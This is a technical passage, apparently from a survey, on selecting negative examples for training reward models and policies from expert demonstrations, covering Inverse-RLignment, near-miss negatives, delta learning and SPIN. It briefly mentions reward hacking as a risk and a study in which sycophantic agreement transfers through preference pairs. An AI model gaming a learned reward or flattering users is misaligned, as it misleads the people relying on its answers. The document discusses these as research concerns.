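With a perfect classifier, the best negatives for improving an SFT model would be that model's own answers, with the demonstrations as positives. Sun and van der Schaar tried this with real classifiers in 2024, and it worked badly. Pairing the demonstrations with the base model's answers as negatives also worked badly. The pairing that worked used the SFT model's answers as positives and the base model's answers as negatives, leaving out the demonstrations.

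Inverse-RLignment arrives at the question of which negatives to use by way of two versions of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward version, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to anything the expert might write, so the policy spreads its probability widely. The reverse version penalises the policy for writing things the expert wouldn't, so the policy concentrates on answers the expert gives often. Minimising the reverse version requires the expert's probability of giving an answer, which nobody knows, but a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers can estimate the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's.

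Strictly, the trainer has to refit that classifier whenever the policy changes. Sun and van der Schaar thought this was too unstable and took too much compute for language models, so they fitted a classifier once, froze it and looked for the highest-scoring answers. Because no later round could correct mistakes, the results depended heavily on the pairs they trained it on.

### The argument about authorship

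A small model's answers differ from GPT-4's in quality, but also in favourite verbs, layout and many other habits that don't make an answer better or worse. Sun and van der Schaar drew quality and authorship as two separate axes. Training can move the small model along the quality axis, but it remains a different model, so the gap on the authorship axis stays. A classifier can separate the two models' answers using either axis, and nothing in the loss makes it use quality.

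Fine-tuning narrows the quality gap but, on this account, leaves the authorship gap unchanged, so Sun and van der Schaar expected reward hacking to be more likely with SFT negatives than with base-model negatives.

To fix this, Inverse-RLignment replaced the expert's answers with the SFT model's and trained the classifier to distinguish them from the base model's. The two models are the same network before and after fine-tuning, so the classifier shouldn't be able to rely on a different author's writing habits. The SFT model's answers are also better on average, so the labels still carry some information about quality.

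Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers teaches a model GPT-4's habits along with its merits, and classifiers can tell a pretrained model from its instruction-tuned version almost every time. A classifier trained on base and SFT answers can therefore still rely on many stylistic cues. But every cue it finds is something the SFT model actually does, whereas a classifier trained on GPT-4's answers may depend on cues that appear in the small model's answers only by accident.

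### Selecting among the SFT model's answers

*Inverse-RLignment* used prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that also contains human preference labels. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. On the Harmless task, the model to improve was GPT-2, and GPT-4's content filter blocked many of the 42,500 training prompts, leaving 25,600 demonstrations. On the Helpful task, the model was Gemma 2B, with 42,700 demonstrations.

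Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier on each of the three pairings, plus an ordinary reward model on the human preference labels for comparison. They then used each reward to select the best of $N$ answers from the SFT model. They used public reward models in place of human judges to score each selected answer and compare it with one generated without random sampling. The table gives the results for the Harmless task, where the SFT model scored 1.79 without selection and GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.70.

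| Positives | Negatives | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model's answers | Base model's answers | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations | Base model's answers | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations | SFT model's answers | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |
| Answers people preferred | Answers people rejected | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |

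The base-against-SFT reward also ranked first among the three pairings on the Helpful task. There is much weaker evidence that SFT negatives are worse than base negatives when both are paired with demonstrations. Base negatives did better at all five values of $N$ tested, as predicted, but never by more than the wider of the two error ranges.

GPT-4 then compared the answers picked by the base-against-SFT reward with the SFT model's ordinary answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer both times. On the Harmless task, the picked answers won 67.7% of comparisons and lost 17.6%. On the Helpful task, they won 93.2% and lost 2.9%. Against answers picked by the preference-trained reward, they won 42.2% and lost 22.7% on Harmless, and won 31.8% and lost 38.3% on Helpful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

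Sun and van der Schaar describe the two rewards as matched, which is a fair summary of one win and one narrow loss, but the comparison may overstate how well their method works. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a reward that favours habits the SFT model picked up from GPT-4 might score well because the chosen answers resemble GPT-4's own, rather than because they are better. The preference-trained reward was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained on other models' answers but used to rank the SFT model's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a later survey by the same two researchers, lists this kind of mismatch among the main obstacles in reward modelling.

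The amount of selection behind the GPT-4 results is also unclear. Sun and van der Schaar put it at about 10 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model. By the usual formula, best-of-$N$ selection produces a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so 10 nats would require about 60,000 candidates per prompt. The largest $N$ they mention is 1,000, which gives at most 5.9 nats.

### Why did the demonstrations do so badly?

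With both rewards trained on demonstrations, the score fell with every increase in $N$, so they selected bad answers quite reliably. If a classifier had learned only irrelevant habits of style, selecting with it would be like picking at random, and the score would stay flat as $N$ grew. The authorship argument explains why a reward might be useless, but it doesn't by itself explain why the reward favored worse answers.

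On the Harmless task, wrong labels may be part of the explanation. The SFT model's answers outscored the demonstrations on average, 1.79 to 1.70, so a classifier trained with SFT negatives was learning to rank the lower-scoring group higher. Sun and van der Schaar note that GPT-4 declined some of the test prompts, which may have lowered its average. The filter had also removed about 40% of the training prompts. If those were the ones that most needed a firm refusal, the remaining demonstrations would be a poor guide to harmlessness. The wrong-label explanation fits the SFT negatives better than the base-model ones, since GPT-2 presumably scored below the demonstrations before fine-tuning.

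Answer length may also help explain the result. The evaluation capped answers at 48 tokens on Harmless and 128 on Helpful, the average lengths of the demonstrations. If the training negatives had the same cap, many of them would have stopped mid-sentence while the demonstrations ended properly, and a classifier could have used that difference to tell them apart. The winning pairing, base against SFT answers, wouldn't have had this problem because both sides would have been cut short.

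The Helpful task is the better test of the authorship argument, because the SFT model stayed worse than the demonstrator and the labels were right on average. The base-against-SFT pairing still performed best. But nobody measured which features the classifiers had learned, for instance by rewriting GPT-4's answers in the small model's style and training again. The experiment shows that raw demonstrations failed in this set-up, and authorship is one of several plausible reasons.

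In the same paper, the pairs of demonstrations and base-model negatives that produced a harmful reward for selection were useful for training a policy directly. Sun and van der Schaar ran DPO on those pairs, and the resulting models scored higher on both tasks than models trained by DPO on the human preference data. One likely reason is that DPO started from the base model, for which almost any move toward GPT-4's answers was an improvement. The frozen reward was used to rank answers from a model whose answers had already moved most of the way toward GPT-4's.

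### What the trained classifier adds

The best possible score for the winning pairing is the log ratio between two models that the trainer already has:

$$s^*(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x).$$

When GPT-4's demonstrations are the positives, a classifier is necessary because GPT-4's probabilities are unavailable. Here, a forward pass gives each of the two probabilities, so the classifier only estimates, from a finite sample, a number that the trainer could compute exactly.

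The learned reward also can't contain any information about the expert that the SFT model lacks, because the SFT model's answers are its only source of information about the demonstrations. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) observes more generally that passing data through a reward model can only lose information. It nevertheless finds that reward models help when judging an answer is simpler than writing one, because a simple rule is easier to learn from limited data. A classifier might therefore do better than the exact ratio by keeping the broad differences between the two models and ignoring the noise in their token probabilities.

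Sun and van der Schaar compared the classifier with the exact ratio in a January 2025 revision, on the Harmless task only. Selecting with the exact ratio scored 1.93 at $N=2$, 2.28 at $N=10$ and 2.38 at $N=50$, slightly above the classifier each time. The differences are within the error ranges, so the two seem equally good. The classifier saves memory and computation because it can be a small addition to one model, while the exact ratio needs both models loaded to score an answer, and a third if the policy is being trained at the same time.

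### Going further than fine-tuning did

A reward built from the SFT model might seem unable to improve on it. Whether it can depends on where the policy starts. If the base model is the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is simply the SFT model, and nothing is gained. If the SFT model is the reference, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

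which takes whatever fine-tuning changed and changes it further. Sun and van der Schaar call this extrapolation.

In the earlier invented example, the expert gave answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the base model with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the SFT model with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Extrapolating with $\beta = 2$ gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, which is closer to the expert than the SFT model was. Using $\beta = 1$ gives 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05, which overshoots. Some extrapolation helped because fine-tuning had moved the model toward the expert but not far enough, but the reward contains no information about how far to extrapolate.

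It also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the version of the example where fine-tuning went too far and produced 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, extrapolating with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, so answer B almost disappears, although the expert gives it 30% of the time. In the bread example, the base model mentioned starch and the SFT model gave drying as the cause. If that is typical of the two models, a base-against-SFT reward favours the wrong explanation. A classifier trained on the expert's answer might have caught the mistake.

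So the reward can make a policy better than the SFT model and, on some measures, better than the expert. At $N=50$, the Harmless responses selected with it scored 2.33, compared with 1.70 for the demonstrations. But the reward can't add anything from the demonstrations that fine-tuning missed.

Two studies from October 2025 applied the idea to reinforcement learning, replacing the classifier with a log ratio. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on public demonstrations, then trained them further on prompts from a different dataset, using the SFT-to-base log ratio as the reward. Mistral-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. Its win rate in a test of chat quality rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% after a correction for length, so longer answers probably account for much of that gain.

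The results for Llama-3-8B were more mixed. Accuracy at following explicit instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions, when the model reasoned step by step, fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. Extrapolation alone doesn't explain this pattern, because pushing SFT's changes further would be expected to help the science score most. Compared with the pretrained model, SFT had roughly doubled that score, from 13.0% to 25.7%, and had barely changed the instruction-following score, from 28.3% to 28.4%.

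Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, replaced the base model in the ratio with a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, and gave a reward for each token rather than one for the whole answer. They used the same 100,000 prompts for both stages, so the results can't be due to new prompts. Four pretrained models with four to eight billion parameters did better on instruction-following tests after the further training than after SFT alone.

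They also give an example in which the ratio detected a substantive error. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation of overtime pay, the reward fell at the wrong digit but stayed about the same on the surrounding tokens. One altered answer is only an illustration, but it shows that a ratio between two stages of the same model can reflect more than style. Li and colleagues prove that a gain in this reward raises the true reward by at least that gain minus $2H$ times the largest error on any token, where $H$ is the answer's length in tokens. For a 300-token answer, an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a gain of 6.

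Neither study repeated the three-way comparison, and no independent replication appears to exist. The 2025 survey restates the derivation without a new test. The evidence is therefore limited to two small models and one family of prompts, and the comparison used frozen rewards only to select answers. Sun and van der Schaar said they lacked the computing power to try retraining the classifier as the policy changed.

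Later systems went back to using raw demonstrations as positives. Wiliński and colleagues, who cite the 2024 experiment, did this in 2026 and refitted their feature-based classifier as the policy changed.

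## Weak, near-miss and deliberately corrupted negatives

A trainer who uses expert demonstrations as positives still has to decide how hard the negatives should be. "Hard" can mean that the negative generator is strong overall, that a particular negative is close to its demonstration, or that the two answers differ in only a few features.

A negative's quality and its similarity to the demonstration don't always go together. Changing one digit in an expert's solution gives a negative that is nearly identical to the demonstration, however strong the model being trained is. A strong chat model's answer can be as good as the expert's and still differ in length, layout and dozens of word choices. An expert answer cut off halfway is much worse than the original but differs from it only in the missing ending.

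A formula from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measures how much any one feature helps the classifier. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_+$ of the demonstrations and a share $p_-$ of the negatives, and the two answers in a pair are independent samples. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or both lack it, picks out the demonstration with accuracy

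$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_+ - p_-|.$$

In the earlier example, the expert greeted the user in 2% of answers and the base model in 80%, so a classifier that looks only at the greeting is 89% accurate. If the expert is always correct, a classifier that looks only at correctness is 95% accurate when the generator is correct 10% of the time, 75% when it is correct half the time, and 55% when it is correct 90% of the time. As the generator improves, correctness becomes a weaker cue, and style becomes relatively more useful to the classifier unless the generator's style also moves closer to the expert's.

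### Near misses in multiple-choice tests

The clearest evidence for close negatives comes from Hamdan and Yuret. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then ranked each question's options by comparing the two copies. Because they trained the copies separately, they could vary the number of negatives without changing the positives.

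Accuracy jumped between 64 and 256 negatives. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight training updates and added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers in ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret report that training with negatives improved accuracy by up to ten times as much per example, but only during this phase. The positives hardly mattered, since the curve looked much the same when the untouched pretrained model replaced the copy trained on correct answers. A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret concluded that the model already knew the material and had to learn to distinguish right answers from plausible wrong ones.

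Wrong options from the same question worked best as negatives, giving the 81% accuracy reported earlier. Unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a chemistry question, still gave about 70%, compared with 66% for fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

The density ratio suggests why even random answers from elsewhere help as negatives. They carry no information about the question, so the second copy learns how likely such text is in general. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the first copy's then measures how well an option fits this particular question. Wrong options from the same question are more useful because they teach the second copy which mistakes are plausible for that question.

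This is good evidence that near misses can be more informative, but the setting is unusually favorable to them. The wrong options in the test resemble the ones in training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. However, a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so learning to recognize machine-written text may explain part of the gain. The people who wrote the science questions had already marked every near miss as wrong.

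### When the near miss is correct

Nobody grades the negatives in a set of contrast pairs, so some are false negatives, meaning answers that are as good as the demonstration. A negative is more likely to be a false negative the closer it is to its demonstration.

In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024), Liu, Song and colleagues tried to remove false negatives by discarding the answers closest to the demonstration. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from an SFT model, measured each one's similarity to the demonstration with a text-embedding model, and on two chat datasets kept only the least similar quarter. They then trained the SFT model with DPO, using the demonstration as the positive and one of the remaining answers as the negative. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, the models trained on the two datasets scored 6.75 and 7.28, compared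 with 6.55 and 7.06 when the negative was a randomly chosen answer from the same SFT model.

With the generator and the demonstrations fixed, more distant negatives did better, the opposite of the multiple-choice result. This is probably because Hamdan and Yuret knew their near misses were wrong, while Liu and colleagues didn't know whether theirs were. The filter is crude because an embedding can place an unusually worded correct answer far from the demonstration and a solution with one wrong digit close to it. The average over six knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, so the benefit seems limited to chat.

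In *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) kept the close answers as negatives but penalised them less. They trained OpenLlama-3B on human-written answers, with 11 of the model's own answers to each prompt as negatives. When the loss only ranked the human answer above all the others, the trained model's answers beat the human ones in 56.0% of GPT-3.5's comparisons. When the loss also ranked the negatives by their similarity to the human answer, the figure was 64.3%. Plain fine-tuning for the same number of steps gave 50.5%. The full ranking places a nearly perfect negative below the demonstration but above the other negatives, so a false negative does less damage.

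The study also tested easily produced corruptions: answers to other prompts, human answers cut off at random, and human answers with 15% of the tokens resampled. A ranked mixture of these reached only 60.8%, even with five times as many training steps. The model's own answers were better negatives, although the study used small, old models and a weak judge.

### Corrupting the expert's solutions

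On questions with a short final answer, a trainer can find many of the false negatives directly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this in a method called R-AIRL, which treats a policy output as a positive if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's solution and as a negative if it reaches a different one.

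The remaining negatives are corrupted copies of the expert's solutions. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Fanconi and colleagues flipped arithmetic signs, changed numbers slightly, or swapped the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and general exam questions, they had ChatGPT write a plausible argument for each wrong option. The expert's style therefore appears among the negatives and the policy's style among the positives, so authorship predicts the label much less reliably.

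Training starts with 250 steps in which only the discriminator learns, so that the policy doesn't begin by chasing an almost random reward. The policy and the discriminator then train together for 400 steps, with three discriminator updates for each policy update. The appendix doesn't test the method without this warm-up, a question that work on distillation has taken up. It does test the choice of training pairs, using Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K:

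| Data for the discriminator | Policy's accuracy | Gain from reranking | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert solutions positive, all policy outputs negative | 31% | +4 points | 62% |
| Policy outputs sorted by final answer | 56% | +8 points | 77% |
| Sorted, with changed numbers | 58% | +10 points | 78% |
| Sorted, with swapped numbers | 56% | +15 points | 84% |
| Sorted, with flipped signs | 56% | +18 points | 85% |

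Reranking here means best-of-N selection. AUROC is the chance that the reward scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%.

Most of the improvement in the policy came from sorting outputs by final answer. Sorting removes correct outputs from the negatives, but it also adds the policy's own writing to the positives, which makes authorship less useful for telling the two apart. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase from 31% to 56% came from each change.

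Corruption made the reward better at ranking solutions, but the trained policy performed about the same. It also seems to have made the reward less dependent on style. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without sorting to 0.47 with it, and to 0.54 with all the corruptions. Its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when the corruptions were added.

In the main experiments, the best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% after SFT. Fanconi and colleagues describe this as learning without a verifier, but that overstates the result. When the expert's final answer is right, checking whether the policy's answer matches it is the same as checking whether the policy is right. A grant abstract has no final answer to compare, so the method's most valuable step can't be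 used there.

Their test of whether the reward can find the faulty step in a solution has a similar weakness. They changed a sign or a number in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With the best model, this drop was within seven tokens of the change 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. But the discriminator had been trained on the same kinds of changes. Models also make mistakes such as misreading the question or choosing the wrong method, and nobody has measured how well the reward locates those.

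### A weak model's answers over a weaker model's

Another line of work is much more favorable to weak negatives. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that preference training depends mostly on the difference in quality between two answers, so even a pair of poor answers can improve a good model. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

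Before training, Tülu averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.5 for the larger Qwen model and 45.8 for the smaller one. Training raised Tülu's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. Imitating weak answers usually hurt performance. In a pilot experiment with other weak data, SFT on the preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

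The positives in these experiments came from models no better than the one in training, not from experts, so the results can't show that a weak generator is the best source of negatives to pair with expert demonstrations. They do support labeling samples by author when one author is clearly better. GPT-4o agreed with the label based on model size for 80.5% of the pairs, and retraining on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, which was no improvement. If GPT-4o was right about the pairs where it disagreed, nearly a fifth of the negatives were better than their positives, yet they did no visible harm.

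In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, but after this training it wrote 81. The pairs favored more headings without indicating how many were enough. A policy trained on demonstrations faces the same risk if experts use slightly more headings than the negative generator does.

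A bigger gap helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Performance improved with the gap in scores until the gap reached about 0.55, and then levelled off. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports that using better models to write the answers in an older preference pipeline brought no improvement until the developers also widened the gap between the two answers in a pair.

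Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied reasoning problems, taking all the negatives from one weak model. When they used stronger models to write the positives, mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on science and programming, which weren't in the training data, rose. They then took both positives and negatives from a single model and tried every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The trained model's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the positives were incorrect and the negatives correct.

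That last result is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on quality. Reversing the labels in one of Geng and colleagues' experiments made the model worse, as one would expect. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, something other than correctness must have produced part of the gain, perhaps the reasoning in the solutions or just the extra training. On science questions, correct negatives lowered the score by about half a point compared with incorrect ones, so false negatives did a little harm there.

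### The habits of a fixed pair

Curci and colleagues found less benefit from pairing answers from two fixed models. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. With the same prompts but answers from only one larger and one smaller model, the score changed by an average of −0.1 points across several such model pairs.

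They blame cues like those in the formula. In answer pairs from two Qwen3 models, the larger model's answer was longer 82% of the time. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier given only the formatting of their answers to mathematics problems still separated them with an AUROC of 83%. For another pair of models, the AUROC was 100%. More data doesn't help, because every new pair of answers contains the same cue. The answers may also differ in more than style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass to the trained model through pairs on neutral subjects, and that the effect varies with the two models that wrote them.

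It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with the same recipe. The two studies used different prompts, generators and trained models, and Curci and colleagues couldn't remove the style cues to test their explanation directly. They found that drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, worked better than single pairs for three of the four models they trained. For Gemma2-2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

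Using several negative generators should help less when the positives are demonstrations. In the nine-model experiment, a mid-ranked model's answer could be the positive in one pair and the negative in another, so its habits partly cancelled out. With demonstrations, the expert's answers are always positive. In the formula, $p_-$ becomes an average over the generators but $p_+$ doesn't change, so a phrase that only the expert uses remains a reliable cue. Corrupting the expert's answers addresses this more directly, because the phrase then appears in both the positives and the negatives.

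### How strong should the generator be?

When negatives come from a weak generator, their labels are mostly right and correctness is a strong cue. But they share the problems of the distant negatives described earlier, because easy cues such as fluency keep the reward from learning the others, and the density ratio is hard to estimate. A strong generator can expose finer mistakes, but more of its answers are false negatives.

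Few experiments, if any, compare weaker, equal and stronger generators of negatives while keeping one set of expert demonstrations as the positives. The nearest evidence is in Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets. In some of them, the positives came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong enough to count as an expert for Tülu. Tülu improved when the negatives came from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, but became worse than before training when they came from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Those were the only two of the 21 datasets that did harm.

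Geng and colleagues noticed that DPO was lowering the probability of both answers in those pairs. They suspect this is especially harmful when even the negative is much better than anything the model would write, because training then suppresses good behaviour. A separate discriminator may have less of this problem, since reinforcement learning applies its score only to answers the policy produces, but no one seems to have tested that.

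Their theoretical model also bears on the choice, though they used it for a different purpose. It treats the student, the author of the positives and the author of the negatives as linear classifiers, each a direction in space whose accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of those angles, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three unit-length directions perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which represent their errors. Training at first improves the student if

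$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle > 0.$$

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero and a gap in accuracy between the two teachers is usually enough for the student to improve. For example, if there are more than 2,000 dimensions, a student that is 80% accurate improves with at least 90% of the possible pairs of teachers in which one is 70% accurate and the other 60%.

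When the positives come from a perfect expert, $\alpha_c = 1$ and $e_c = 0$. If the generator's errors are unrelated to the student's, $\kappa$ is $(1-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$, so a weaker generator gives faster initial progress. If the student writes its own negatives, $\kappa$ is $1-\alpha_0^2$, which for an 80% accurate student is about five times the value for an unrelated generator of the same accuracy. The student's own negatives move the student directly toward the expert, whereas an unrelated generator's negatives also push it away from mistakes it wasn't making.

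Shared errors can therefore matter more than the generator's strength, which is a reason to use the policy's own answers as negatives. In the linear model, false negatives are harmless because the two halves of the update cancel when the expert and the student give the same label. But the updates don't cancel when two correct answers are worded differently, so a language model trained on its own negatives can still learn to avoid a correct answer because the expert phrased it differently.

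## Negatives from the previous round's model: SPIN and reward learning on fine-tuning data

A policy's own answers show the mistakes it makes, but they go out of date as training changes the policy. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing them in rounds. The method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), needs only a set of demonstrations and a model already fine-tuned on them. It uses an implicit reward, so it has no separate discriminator.

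### One round of SPIN

Call the model at the start of a round $\pi_t$. In the first round it is the SFT model. It writes an answer to every prompt, and those answers are the round's negatives. The trainer then makes a copy, $\pi_\theta$, and trains it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim\pi_t}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

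The trained copy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, writes new answers, and the next round begins.

This is the DPO loss with contrast pairs in place of preference data and a reference model that changes every round. Chen and colleagues derive it from a two-player game. The first player scores answers to separate the demonstrations from $\pi_t$'s answers. The second looks for a policy whose answers score well, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. For any score $f$, the second player's best policy is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(f/\beta)$. If the first player may only use scores of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, that best policy is $\pi_\theta$ itself, so training the score produces the next policy without reinforcement learning.

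The density-ratio formula requires the negative generator and the reference to be the same model, and here both are $\pi_t$. If the original SFT model stayed the reference, the KL penalty would pull a policy that already matched the demonstrations back toward the SFT model, as in the earlier calculation for fresh negatives. With $\pi_t$ as the reference, the optimum is to leave that policy unchanged.

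Chen and colleagues prove that a round of training leads to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

provided that the model can represent this distribution and training finds the global minimum. This is the earlier formula for the best policy with $\pi_t$ in both roles, so a single round at $\beta=1$ reaches the demonstrations. A larger $\beta$ takes smaller steps. In the invented example where the expert gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the SFT model with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a round at $\beta=5$ gives about 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18.

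When $\beta$ is small, each round overshoots the expert's log-odds. Let the error be the difference between the policy's and the expert's log-odds of one answer against another. Under the formula, each round multiplies this error by $1-1/\beta$. The factor is 0.8 at $\beta=5$ but −9 at $\beta=0.1$, where the error grows ninefold and changes sign. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives A 91% of the time after the first round and almost never gives C. After the second round, it gives C, the expert's rarest answer, almost every time. Rounds trained to their optimum converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5.

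Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for all but their last round. The policy did not swing back and forth, presumably because training stopped far short of the optimum, after two passes over the data at a very low learning rate.

### Where the process can stop

The main theorem in the SPIN paper concerns when another round would leave the model unchanged. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstration distribution exactly, and that the loss is a convex, decreasing function $\ell$ of the score gap with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss above meets this condition on the loss. If $\pi_t$ matches the demonstration distribution, it is a global minimum of the next round's loss for every $\beta$. If it doesn't match, there is some $\beta$ for which it isn't a global minimum.

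The first half follows from convexity. When the demonstrations and the negatives come from the same distribution, the score gap averages zero for any candidate $\pi_\theta$. The average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average gap, so no candidate's average loss can be below $\ell(0)$. The current model $\pi_t$ reaches this minimum because it gives every pair a gap of zero.

For the second half, consider the candidate that matches the demonstrations while $\pi_t$ doesn't. Its average gap is

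$$\beta\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_t)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,p_{\text{demo}})\big],$$

which is positive. If $\beta$ is small enough, the loss is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so a positive average gap brings it below $\ell(0)$.

The theorem identifies the only fixed point, but it doesn't show that training reaches it. At $\beta=0.1$, exact training would move away from that point. The theorem also concerns the distribution behind the demonstrations, whereas a real dataset usually has one answer per prompt. A model that matched such a dataset perfectly would have memorised it.

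### Four rounds on Zephyr

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts at random from the same set and used only the first exchange of each dialogue. OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat answers, so the expert in this experiment was a stronger model, although the paper describes SPIN as a way to get more from human-annotated data. The table gives the average score over the six tests of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, along with separate scores for the two tests that improved most, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K.

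| Model | Average | Gain | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | | 43.73 | 26.76 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 49.18 | 35.10 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 55.17 | 35.78 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 54.91 | 38.06 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 54.90 | 38.97 |

Those two tests account for nearly four fifths of the total gain. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Winogrande, a test of common sense, fell slightly. Another pass of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23, so the demonstrations still contained useful information that SFT was no longer extracting. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.31, a score that SPIN passed in its second round.

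One of the paper's examples suggests what the model was learning. When asked how most people in Southampton commute, the SFT model gave exact percentages that were probably invented. The demonstration began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no figures. This answer is better, but a classifier could also detect the disclaimer without using any facts about Southampton.

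The 0.19-point gain in round 4 is weak evidence of how much was left to learn, because Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes keep the model closer to where it was. Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a process approaching its limit, which is plausible, but these changes could also have made the gains smaller.

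SPIN tested whether new negatives were necessary by training on the first round's negatives for more passes. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and further training didn't match the second round. This is good evidence that a fixed set of SFT negatives eventually stops helping. But the new negatives may not be the only cause of the second round's gain, because that round also updated the reference model, which lets the policy move further from the SFT model for the same KL penalty.

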